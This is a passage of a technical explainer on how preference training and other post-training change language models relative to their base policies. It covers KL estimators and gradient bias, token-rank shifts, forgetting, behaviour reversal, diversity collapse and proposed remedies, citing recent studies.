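Formatting can also distort the comparison. Chat models are trained with special markers around each turn of a conversation, and these markers may be rare in a pretrained model's training data. If the unfamiliar markers lower the probability that the pretrained model gives an answer, the log ratio overstates the effect of training on the answer itself.

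### Rare outputs

Scoring a text takes much less computation than sampling from a model until it produces that text. If an answer has a probability of one in a million, it takes about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Detecting that training has doubled its probability takes many times more samples. Running the answer through each model once gives its probability before and after training, however small.

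A score applies to one exact wording, though, and a behaviour such as threatening the user can be worded in countless ways. If the behaviour is rare under the base policy but common under the trained model, one can estimate the base policy's rate from the trained model's samples. Each sampled answer y gets the value π_base(y) / π(y) if it shows the behaviour and zero if it doesn't, and the average of these values is the estimate. In the example, the trained model opens with "Definitely" 75% of the time, and the ratio for that word is 1/15. The average is 0.75 × 1/15 = 0.05, which is the base policy's rate.

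This method misses forms of the behaviour that the trained model no longer produces, so it can underestimate the base rate. For long answers, the ratios can also differ by many orders of magnitude, and a few samples then largely determine the average.

### KL divergence from samples

Nobody can list every answer a language model might give, so researchers estimate KL divergence from samples. As with the two averages above, the estimate depends on which model supplies the samples. Samples from the trained model reveal little about the answers it has stopped giving. Sampling from the base policy includes those answers, but the result then depends on exactly how small their probabilities are under the trained model.

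KL divergence also grows with response length. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO in *The Imitation Game*, and its smoothed KL divergence from the starting model stayed below 0.004. If that is an average per token, as training logs usually report, the total could still reach about 5 nats over a typical answer late in training, which was 1,330 tokens long.

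*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares K1 and K3, two common ways to turn samples into an estimate. For a token sampled from the trained model, let r be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the trained model.

K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r

K1 is the ordinary log ratio. K3 adds r − 1, which averages zero over the trained model's samples, so both estimators average to the correct value. For the opening word in the example, that value is 1.71. K1 is −1.61 for the sample "It's" and 2.71 for "Definitely", while K3 always lies between 0.90 and 2.39, so K3 reaches the same precision with about a twentieth as many samples.

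K3 can give far too low an estimate of the KL divergence when training has almost eliminated a common kind of answer. Suppose half of the base policy's answers begin with "It's", and training reduces this to one in a million without changing the relative proportions of the others. The true KL divergence is 0.69. A thousand samples will almost certainly include no answer beginning with "It's", in which case K1 gives 0.69 but K3 gives 0.19. K3 is correct on average only because the one-in-a-million sample would contribute about 500,000. This error is a realistic risk because preference training can eliminate whole kinds of answers.

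### Biased gradients

A KL estimator that is correct on average can still push training in the wrong direction. Developers either subtract the KL estimate from the reward or add it to the loss and differentiate it. Shah and colleagues derived the average gradient for each combination of estimator and placement, and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems.

| Estimator | Where it enters | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
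|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

Adding the k1 estimate of KL divergence to the loss as a penalty does not hold the model near the reference policy. The penalty's gradient is the gradient of the log probability of the model's own samples, which averages zero because probabilities always add up to one, so the penalty only adds noise.

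K3 in the loss is the version that GRPO made popular. For a single token, its average gradient is

−Σ π(y) × ( π_ref(y) / π(y) ) × ∇log π(y) = −Σ π_ref(y) × ∇log π(y)

This is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the mass-covering direction, rather than of the divergence in the RLHF objective. It penalises different changes but still keeps the model near the reference policy, which may be why training stayed stable.

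Two runs with the same β can therefore end up at different distances from the reference policy, so β can't replace measuring that distance. When training uses answers from an older copy of the model, none of the four combinations has the correct gradient on average. In the on-policy experiments, the combination with the correct gradient (K1 in the reward) produced better models on both maths and unrelated science questions.

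### How the base policy ranks the trained model's tokens

A third measure uses ranks instead of probabilities. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a chat model answer 1,000 prompts by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. They called a token unshifted if it ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

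Llama-2-7B's chat version produced the base model's most likely token 77.7% of the time, and one of its three most likely tokens 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were often words such as "However", "cannot" and "Thank", which set the tone of an answer or begin a refusal. Words that carried factual content were mostly the base model's most likely token. The two models also differed less later in the response.

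Lin and colleagues concluded that this training mainly teaches style and that knowledge comes from pretraining. They supported this by prompting base models with a system prompt and three example answers. With strong base models, this matched or beat the chat versions in their tests. But the token count understates the change. The base model is always given the chat model's preceding words, so after an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", it is continuing an assistant's answer that it would probably never have started on its own. If 22.3% of tokens differ from the base model's most likely token, the base model on its own would depart from the chat model's answer after about four tokens on average, and sooner if the differences cluster at the start. A single changed token can also turn an answer into a refusal.

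Training can change a token's probability a lot without changing its rank, or change its rank with only a small shift in probability. Suppose the base policy gives its top token a probability of 0.34 and two others 0.33 each. Training could raise the top token to 0.99 and leave its rank the same. A tiny change could instead put one of the others first, and the measure would then count the trained model's top token as different from the base policy's.

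Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to models trained on reasoning problems, comparing SFT with GRPO.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

(The GRPO row adds up to 100.1% because of rounding.) GRPO changed far fewer ranks than SFT. On Qwen3-8B, it still raised the average over six general reasoning benchmarks more, from 60.2 to 63.8, compared with 61.7 for SFT. Shifted tokens after SFT included words that describe a task, such as "requested" and "allowed", while those after GRPO included "count", "sum" and "operation". Zhang and colleagues infer that SFT copied more of the training data's phrasing and that GRPO made targeted changes to reasoning.

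The ranks alone don't establish that interpretation. A token that already ranks first counts as unshifted even if its probability rises, so GRPO could have made many of the 95.1% of tokens that were unshifted considerably more likely. The runs also differed in more than the method. SFT used a learning rate five times as high and ran for about 1,500 steps, against 190 for GRPO. GRPO included a small KL penalty, and its reward came from checking final answers, not from preferences. The starting models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, had already been post-trained, so the 95.1% isn't comparable with the 77.7% that Lin and colleagues measured from a pretrained model.

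### The likelihood of human responses

Another way to compare a trained model with its base policy is to measure how well each predicts what people do. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. In one experiment, participants pressed one key if a word existed in English and another if it didn't. The researchers gave each model the transcript and recorded the probability it assigned to the key the person pressed.

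They compared pretrained and finished models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. In almost every direct comparison, the finished model gave the human responses a lower likelihood. The average effect was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, measured in Cohen's d, which divides the average difference by the standard deviation. By the usual convention, even 0.2 is a small effect. Across Qwen generations, however, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew:

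| Generation | Average effect (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The pretrained models became better at predicting people over the same generations, so a decline in those models doesn't explain the growing gap. The gap was largest for experiments on language and reasoning. Telling either the pretrained or the instruction-tuned models a participant's age, nationality and other details hardly helped, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02.

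A model may assign a lower likelihood to people's choices only because it has become too confident, not because it predicts different choices. Suppose people choose option A 70% of the time. A model that gives A a probability of 0.70 has an average negative log likelihood of 0.61. If it gives A a probability of 0.95 instead, the average rises to 0.93, which is worse, although it still predicts A and is right equally often.

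Binz and colleagues tested whether sharpening explains the gap. If training only sharpened the distributions, the most probable response would stay the same, so the finished models should have predicted people's choices at least as accurately as the pretrained ones, but they were less accurate. Sharpening therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may account for part of the gap. A more direct test would rescale each model's probabilities to the level of confidence that best fits the human data, then measure how much of the gap remains.

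Training after pretraining can instead make a model better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier and smaller version of the collection. On tasks outside its training set, it predicted people better than it had before fine-tuning, with an average effect of 0.28. Whether training improves or worsens these predictions depends on what it rewards or imitates. For example, an assistant that answers reasoning problems correctly will be worse at predicting people's mistakes.

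The likelihood a model assigns to human responses doesn't measure its distance from the base policy. Two models can assign the same average likelihood to these responses but different likelihoods to most of them individually, and a model can move far from its base policy and predict people better, as Centaur did.

### Does it matter who wrote the answers?

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar and colleagues compared training methods on small simulated problems and on language models. They found that sampling answers from the current model helped, as did explicitly lowering the probability of poor answers. Sampling helped most when the best answers were unlikely under the reference policy. They attributed these benefits to both techniques being mode-seeking, meaning that they can quickly concentrate probability on a subset of good answers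 instead of covering all of them.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied how far a model moves from its base policy during training. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on science questions with four methods, to distinguish the effect of where the answers come from from the effect of using incorrect answers.

| | Current model's own answers | Fixed answers from other models |
|---|---|---|
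| Correct answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |
| Correct and incorrect answers | GRPO | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples from the model and raises the probability of its correct answers. SimPO, the DPO variant, used incorrect answers from an external model as its rejected answers. Both methods in the left column matched the accuracy of those in the right column with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. Using incorrect answers made little difference. GRPO ran without a KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain why it moved less.

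The experiment compares the methods at equal accuracy, so the on-policy models didn't move less only because they had learned less. But SFT and SimPO both learned from answers that GPT-4o wrote, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of off-policy answers from the effect of a different style.

The advantage has a simple mathematical explanation when answers are either right or wrong. Let p(S) be the probability that the starting model answers a prompt correctly. For any distribution q that contains only correct answers,

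KL( q ‖ p ) = KL( q ‖ p given correct ) − log p(S)

The last term is unavoidable because if the starting model is right 25% of the time, always being right requires a divergence of at least log 4, or 1.39 nats. The first term is zero only if training leaves the relative probabilities of the correct answers unchanged. Suppose short answers account for 20 percentage points of that 25% and long answers for the other 5. A model that learned to give only the long correct answers, and kept their relative probabilities, would have a divergence of log 20, or 3.00 nats. The extra 1.61 nats come from a change of style that wasn't needed for correctness.

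Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training, which includes GRPO, reaches the perfectly accurate policy closest to the starting model, under conditions that real networks don't fully meet. In a small image-classification task, they also calculated nearly ideal labels for SFT, which were always correct and stayed as close as possible to the starting model. SFT on these labels disturbed earlier skills even less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance between new and old skills. Both results suggest that how well a model keeps its earlier skills depends more on the answers it is trained on than on the algorithm.

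They also found that KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. In the image task, a curve based on KL(base ‖ trained) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for KL(trained ‖ base). The change in the network's weights explained at most 58%. For language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured accuracy lost on other tasks, not KL divergence from the starting model. Reinforcement learning matched or beat SFT on the target task in most cases, and lost much less accuracy on other tasks. Removing the KL penalty usually made little difference, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Lowering the learning rate in SFT also reduced forgetting, but it lowered accuracy on the target task.

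One result from Chen, Razin and colleagues complicates the explanation in *RL's Razor*. They ran SFT on correct answers written by the starting model. According to the equation above, these answers come from exactly the perfectly accurate distribution closest to that model, yet this training still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that repeated training on a limited set of answers makes a model favour those answers instead of learning the distribution they came from. Forgetting fell substantially when the researchers generated new answers at the start of each epoch, so using fresh answers seems to matter as well as using familiar ones.

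They also used a simulation to show why a mode-seeking method can preserve old skills. They represented old knowledge and a new task as two peaks of a distribution. When the model had only one peak, the reinforcement learning objective lost slightly more of the overlap with the old peak than SFT did (0.70 against 0.64). When the model had two, the reinforcement learning objective moved the spare peak to the new task and left the old one largely intact, while SFT lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old peak. The two-peak case is probably closer to practice, because language models can represent many kinds of answer at once.

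The reinforcement learning in both papers used checkable rewards of 0 or 1, which limits what the results imply about RLHF. With a pass/fail reward, many answers tie for best, and training can keep the ones the model was already likely to give. A reward model gives almost every answer a different score. Without a KL penalty, the best policy then gives only the top-scoring answer to each prompt, and if that answer was rare, this policy diverges greatly from the base policy. On-policy sampling may still slow the movement, but the proof no longer guarantees that training ends close to the base policy. The SimPO result bears more directly on preference training, because it shows that learning from fixed pairs can move a model further than the task requires.

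### Does reversing a behaviour restore the old probabilities?

A model can return to its old behaviour without returning to its old distribution. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested this with Gemma-2-2B in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They first used SFT to teach the model a behaviour, such as giving safe answers to harmful requests, then used SFT on opposite examples to reverse it. The rate of the behaviour ended within half a percentage point of its original level for safety and film-review sentiment, and within three points for harmful advice. Finally, they scored the texts from the first stage.

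These are average log probabilities per token over three runs. The last two columns show the model after reversal, and their headings give the number of steps in the first stage.

| First-stage texts | Base model | 128 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.044 |
| Positive film reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.863 |
| Negative film reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.902 |
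| Harmful advice | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.143 |

In every case, the texts stayed more likely than under the base model. For safe answers after 1,024 steps, the difference in log-probability is 0.336 nats per token. Over 100 tokens, that makes an answer roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ times as likely as under the base model, yet the model gives safe answers no more often than at the start. This is possible because any particular 100-token answer remains extremely improbable, and because the behaviour rate counts all safe and unsafe answers together.

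Some of this difference does not come from the first stage. Reversing a preference for positive film reviews means training on negative ones, which also teaches the model what film reviews look like and could make positive reviews more likely too. Most of the gain for reviews was already there after 128 steps, so this learning may explain much of the gain. A control that skipped the first stage and trained only on the opposite examples would show how much. The effect of a longer first stage is better evidence that the first stage has a lasting influence. That effect was clear for safe answers, small for reviews, and uneven for harmful advice.

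Huang and colleagues also found that the longer models had originally trained on a behaviour, the faster they relearned it after it was reversed. A developer who checks only how often a behaviour occurs could therefore miss a difference that affects later training. All the stages used SFT, so the size of this effect may differ when DPO or RLHF is reversed.

### Isolating the effect of preference training

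Comparing a pretrained model with a finished one measures the combined effect of every training stage in between. Lin and colleagues compared three such pairs, and only Llama-2-chat had been through RLHF. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had been through only SFT, yet they showed similarly low proportions of shifted tokens and many of the same shifted words, so SFT alone can produce this pattern. Binz and colleagues suggest that RLHF may pull models away from human language, but their comparison can't separate its effect from those of SFT or reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

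Measuring the preference stage requires the checkpoints immediately before and after it. For a fixed answer, the log ratios of successive stages add up:

log( final / pretrained ) = log( SFT / pretrained ) + log( final / SFT )

The total can be positive even if preference training made the answer less likely, because a larger gain during SFT can hide the loss.

The same equation divides up a KL divergence. Averaged over the final model's answers, it becomes

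KL( final ‖ pretrained ) = average SFT log ratio + KL( final ‖ SFT )

The last term measures the movement during the preference stage. The first term can be negative if preference training favoured answers that SFT had made less likely. Adding KL( SFT ‖ pretrained ) to KL( final ‖ SFT ) would not give the total, because the former is averaged over the SFT model's answers and the latter over the final model's. Token ranks don't add up across stages either.

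Neighbouring checkpoints are also easier to compare because the SFT and preference-trained models normally use the same chat markers, which removes most of the formatting problem that affects comparisons with a pretrained model. Since the Allen Institute has released Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints, researchers could score the Psych-201 responses after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning to find the stage at which the model becomes worse at predicting people.

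## Why do preference-trained models give less varied answers?

A preference-trained model asked for a short story several times with the same prompt tends to write similar stories. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, and it often reused the doctor's name and the family relationship. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse or diversity collapse. It can come from the training objective, the raters' judgements, or the example answers the model imitated before preference training.

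### How the objective narrows answers

Suppose a share p of raters prefers one of two answers. Slocum and colleagues show that the RLHF optimum gives that answer a probability proportional to π_ref × p^(1/β). They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. This is why the 80% majority in the earlier two-answer example became 99.9999%. Much smaller majorities grow too. This table assumes that the reference policy gives both answers equally often.

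| Raters who prefer A | A at β = 1 | A at β = 0.1 | A at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |

When raters prefer one answer to another by 51 to 49, a model trained with β = 0.01 almost always gives the preferred one. Few preference datasets could measure such a small difference reliably.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factors cancel, so the answers keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy. If one correct solution starts out 15 times as likely as another, it is still 15 times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of β. Penalising KL divergence in the covering direction doesn't help, because it preserves the ratio too.

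When rewards differ, β determines whether the trained model favors a common answer or a rarer one with a higher reward. In one simulation, the common answer has a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one has a reward of 1, but the common answer is about 6.7 times as likely under the reference policy. The two become equally likely after training at a β of about 0.13. The model favors the common answer above that value and the rarer one below it, and both stay likely only in a narrow range of β.

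To test the theory, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base policy favoured. This is more collapse than the theory predicts, because the exact optimum would keep both numbers in their original ratio.

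The difference probably comes from how reinforcement learning reaches its target. If each answer has an independent score, an average update raises that score in proportion to the answer's probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the model answers "1" 60% of the time, "2" 20% of the time and gives an invalid answer the other 20%, and that valid answers earn a reward of 1 and invalid ones 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the score of "1" rises by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and that of "2" by only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. This makes "1" even more likely relative to "2", although both are equally good. The KL penalty pulls the ratio back, but only weakly when β is as low as 0.001.

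*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this pressure as the main cause of collapse and the KL penalty as only opposing it. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty itself, because a single weight, β, controls both how varied the answers are and how close they stay to the reference policy. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because without any penalty the best policy would give only the top-scoring answer.

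A network that can't represent the optimum may narrow further. Suppose it can learn either a broad policy that is right 95% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.5 from the base, or a narrow one that is right 99% of the time, with a divergence of 3. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the narrow policy scores higher when β, the weight on the KL penalty, is below 0.016. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the general rule that for a small enough β, any advantage in correctness outweighs closeness to the base. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction.

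Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case, in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences, preference collapse. They trace it to lopsided reference policies. At β = 1, if the reference policy almost never gives one of two answers, the trained model almost never gives it either, even if raters are evenly split. In the pairs of answers they sampled, Llama-2-7B usually gave one answer nearly all the probability that the two shared, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

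Part of that imbalance comes from length, since a longer text has a lower probability. The measurement shows that the reference policy strongly affects which texts remain likely after training, but because it compares exact wordings, it doesn't show how often the model still expresses minority opinions.

### Raters who like familiar text

Even a perfect optimiser would narrow a model's answers if the raters preferred typical ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that they do, citing psychological research in which people like text more when it is familiar and easy to process. They write the reward as

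r(y) = true quality + b × log π_ref(y)

where b is the strength of this typicality bias. Putting this reward into the RLHF optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + b/β) × exp( true quality / β )

Among equally good answers, the bias favours those the model was already more likely to write. Suppose one of two equally good jokes starts out twice as likely as the other. Without the bias, it stays twice as likely. If b and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2 and it becomes four times as likely. If b is 0.5 and β is still 0.1, the exponent is 6 and it becomes 64 times as likely.

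The team looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of b was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

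This is good evidence that raters favour likely text, but it doesn't show how large the effect is on a trained model. The fit used the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so one can't insert 0.57 directly into the exponent. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clearly organised answer may be both more probable and more useful, so some of the estimated bias may be good judgement by the raters.

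### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Imitation training can make a model's answers less varied before preference training begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the variety of answers at every stage of Olmo 3's training. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and questions about contested values. Each model answered every prompt 16 times at the same sampling settings. For models that write out their reasoning, they compared only the final answers.

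The main measure is semantic diversity. A separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and semantic diversity is the average distance between the lists for answers to the same prompt. The table shows how much each stage changed semantic diversity, in percentage points, with the base model's diversity as 100%.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
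|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came during SFT, when it imitated answers from only two models. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to these narrow sources. This is consistent with how imitation training works, since it teaches a model to match its examples, including their lack of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model, and can raise or lower its diversity towards that of the target data.

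The −38 in the table's Instruct row is the net result of two rounds of imitation, first on two teachers and then on a broader mixture. The first round produced the Think SFT checkpoint, which had only 38% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's own SFT started from that checkpoint and raised diversity to 62%, a gain of 24 points. Nobody ran the second round directly from the base model, so the experiment can't show how much diversity the broader data would have preserved.

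The same problem affects the comparison of the DPO stages. DPO removed 4 of Think's remaining 38 points, about a tenth, and 23 of Instruct's 62, more than a third. Karouzos and colleagues believe Think lost less because it had little left to lose. But the two models trained on different preference pairs, and Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. Both the starting checkpoint and the pairs differed, so either could explain the gap.

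The six RL-Zero models may have kept their variety partly because training changed their answers so little. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The 93% variety figure for RL-Zero therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally preserves variety. It is also weak evidence about RLHF, because the RL-Zero models' rewards came largely from automatic checks.

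Think's stories varied more in wording than the base model's, but their content was much more alike. The score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting words alone would therefore not have revealed most of the collapse.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, and that loss of variety is not a problem. To separate it from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over the correct ones only. For example, if training lowered the first measure from 0.30 to 0.12 and the second from 0.20 to 0.10, diversity would have fallen by 0.18 among all answers and by 0.10 among correct ones. The narrowing of correct answers would then account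 for about 56% of the total loss, and the removal of errors would account for the rest.

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 83% |
| Maths problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

Nearly all of the variety lost on HumanEval consisted of wrong programs, while most of the variety lost on IFEval consisted of acceptable answers. The code figures may be too low, because a measure of meaning can treat two programs as alike even when they solve a problem differently. Think's correct programs were noticeably uniform when compared by structure instead.

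Another weakness of the split is that the second measure requires at least two correct answers to a prompt. A strong model meets this requirement on harder problems than the base model does, and harder problems tend to allow more varied solutions. Comparing the models only on prompts that both solved at least twice would remove this difference.

### Can a prompt bring the other answers back?

A narrow default matters less if users can ask for something else. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether they can in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, using everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each expressing one side of a cultural contrast such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models to choose one side, then gave them new questions. Some prompts were neutral, while others described one side and told the model to answer accordingly.

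With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions. They did the same on topics left out of the training and when answering in their own words. At first, instructions still got them to give the opposite view, but this worked less well as training went on. When an instruction failed, the models gave the trained answer regardless of which side they had been told to take. RLHF and DPO had the same two effects, and a weaker penalty for moving away from the base policy made the models harder to steer.

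When Dierking and colleagues asked which of two answers expressed the opposite view, the models usually failed on the same questions where steering failed, so most of the steering failures were not refusals. The team then briefly trained Llama-3.1 checkpoints that had almost completely lost both abilities to identify the answers for each side. On new questions, recognition and steering both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default.

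So the suppressed answers become hard to reach before they disappear, if they disappear at all. A small amount of training couldn't have taught the models six cultural values from nothing, although the recognition prompts closely resembled the steering prompts, which probably made recovery easier. The original training was also more one-sided than most real preference training, because every label in the main runs favoured the same side. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions, so a model that always chose the trained side scored zero even though it followed half of them. The suppressed views lasted longer in free-form answers, where some models could still argue for the opposing option after they had stopped picking it.

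### When narrowing costs something

For a problem with one correct answer, narrowing is mostly what users want. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers added 24 points to the base model's accuracy and only 0.4 to Think's, because Think's answers were nearly identical. Think was still more accurate, at about 93% against 80%.

Repeated sampling is more useful when a program can pick out the correct answer. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of problems in one try and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 tries, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, choosing each model's most common answer lowered accuracy for every model because that answer was often the misconception.

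In creative writing, training trades variety for quality. A judge model preferred the stories of Think and Instruct to the base model's over 97% of the time, but 16 stories from the base model contained the equivalent of about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with 2.6 after training. The trained model is better for someone who wants one story but worse for someone who wants ten ideas. It is also worse for readers in general if millions of people receive the same few plots. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that repeated exposure to similar outputs could make human thought more uniform.

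Narrowing is hardest to justify on questions about contested values. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes many such questions, Think's semantic diversity fell by 78%. Think may still have held a range of opinions, because a test for contradictions found that its answers often disagreed with each other, but Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected different viewpoints or incoherence. Instruct's answers contradicted each other less, which suggests that its positions had narrowed as well as its wording.

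### Remedies

Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into its two parts. One part rewards entropy, or variety, and the other rewards text that the reference policy finds likely. Their method, soft preference learning, gives each its own weight, α for entropy and β for the reference policy. The optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp( r(y)/α )

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. A larger α flattens the distribution over whole answers without changing their ranking. The usual way to get more variety is to raise the sampling temperature, but this flattens each token's distribution separately, and a few unlikely tokens can make the rest of an answer nonsense.

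The team tested the method on GSM8K problems that a model rarely solved. With 128 tries, the method solved 10% more problems than DPO, and 4% more than DPO with a raised temperature. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where its most likely approach usually worked.

Preference matching, proposed by Xiao, Li and colleagues, aims to make the model give each answer as often as raters would choose it. They prove that this requires an entropy term with a weight of 1 and no pull towards the reference policy. In practice, the plain version made OPT-1.3B write gibberish, because there are so many nonsense strings that together they can be more likely than the good answers. A good answer whose reward is 10 points higher than a nonsense string's is 22,000 times as likely as that string, but OPT's vocabulary allows 2.5 billion strings of just two tokens.

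Their practical version therefore applies preference matching only to answers that the reference policy finds reasonably likely, and keeps the ordinary penalty for the rest. They tested this version by measuring the KL divergence between the trained model's preferences within pairs of answers and the reward model's. The divergence was 2.23 with standard RLHF and 1.57 with their version on Llama-2-7B, and 1.16 and 0.68 respectively on OPT-1.3B. The trained model's preferences were clearly closer to the reward model's, but still far from matching them.

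GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), picks out answers above a quality threshold and gives the rarer ones a bonus that exactly offsets their lower probability under the reference model. In the test with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs produced both almost equally often. On open-ended chat, answers fell into more distinct types than after ordinary reinforcement learning, but their semantic diversity was no higher and stayed below the base model's.

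These targets differ, for example, when the reference policy gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, but 60% of raters prefer B.

| Target | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| RLHF, β = 1 | 14% |
| RLHF, β = 0.1 | 87% |
| Soft preference learning, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 72% |
| Soft preference learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 55% |
| Preference matching | 60% |
| MARA, if both answers pass the threshold | 50% |

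Which target is right depends on why raters disagree. If 40% of them sincerely prefer A, there is a good case for giving A 40% of the time, but if they chose A by mistake, matching them reproduces the mistake. Slocum and colleagues got the best results from intermediate values of α and suggest that noise in the preference data may be one reason. Xiao, Li and colleagues require matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer. For contested values, Dierking and colleagues propose that developers choose the mix of perspectives directly and penalise departures from it. In preliminary tests, this penalty moved a model closer to the chosen mix on one value while training rewarded the model on a different value.

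Users can get more varied answers from a trained model by changing the prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask for several answers at once, each with a probability, as in "Tell 5 jokes with their probabilities". In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. Much of the gain comes from asking for a list, because the earlier answers are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them. For jokes, the diversity score was 30.0 with single requests, 58.8 with a plain list and 62.5 with probabilities. For poems, the scores were 11.4, 18.3 and 21.9, so the probabilities accounted for a larger share of the gain.

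This method works because a model can often describe a range of answers that it doesn't produce when asked for one at a time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for equally likely options, more than 94% of separate requests returned the same one. For some prompts, the most likely option led by over 14 nats. Even doubling the sampling temperature from 1 to 2 would leave a lead of 7 nats, or odds of about 1,100 to 1. Asking for a list with probabilities avoids this problem only if the model can still recall the other answers. The most heavily trained models in the steering experiments often couldn't even recognise them.
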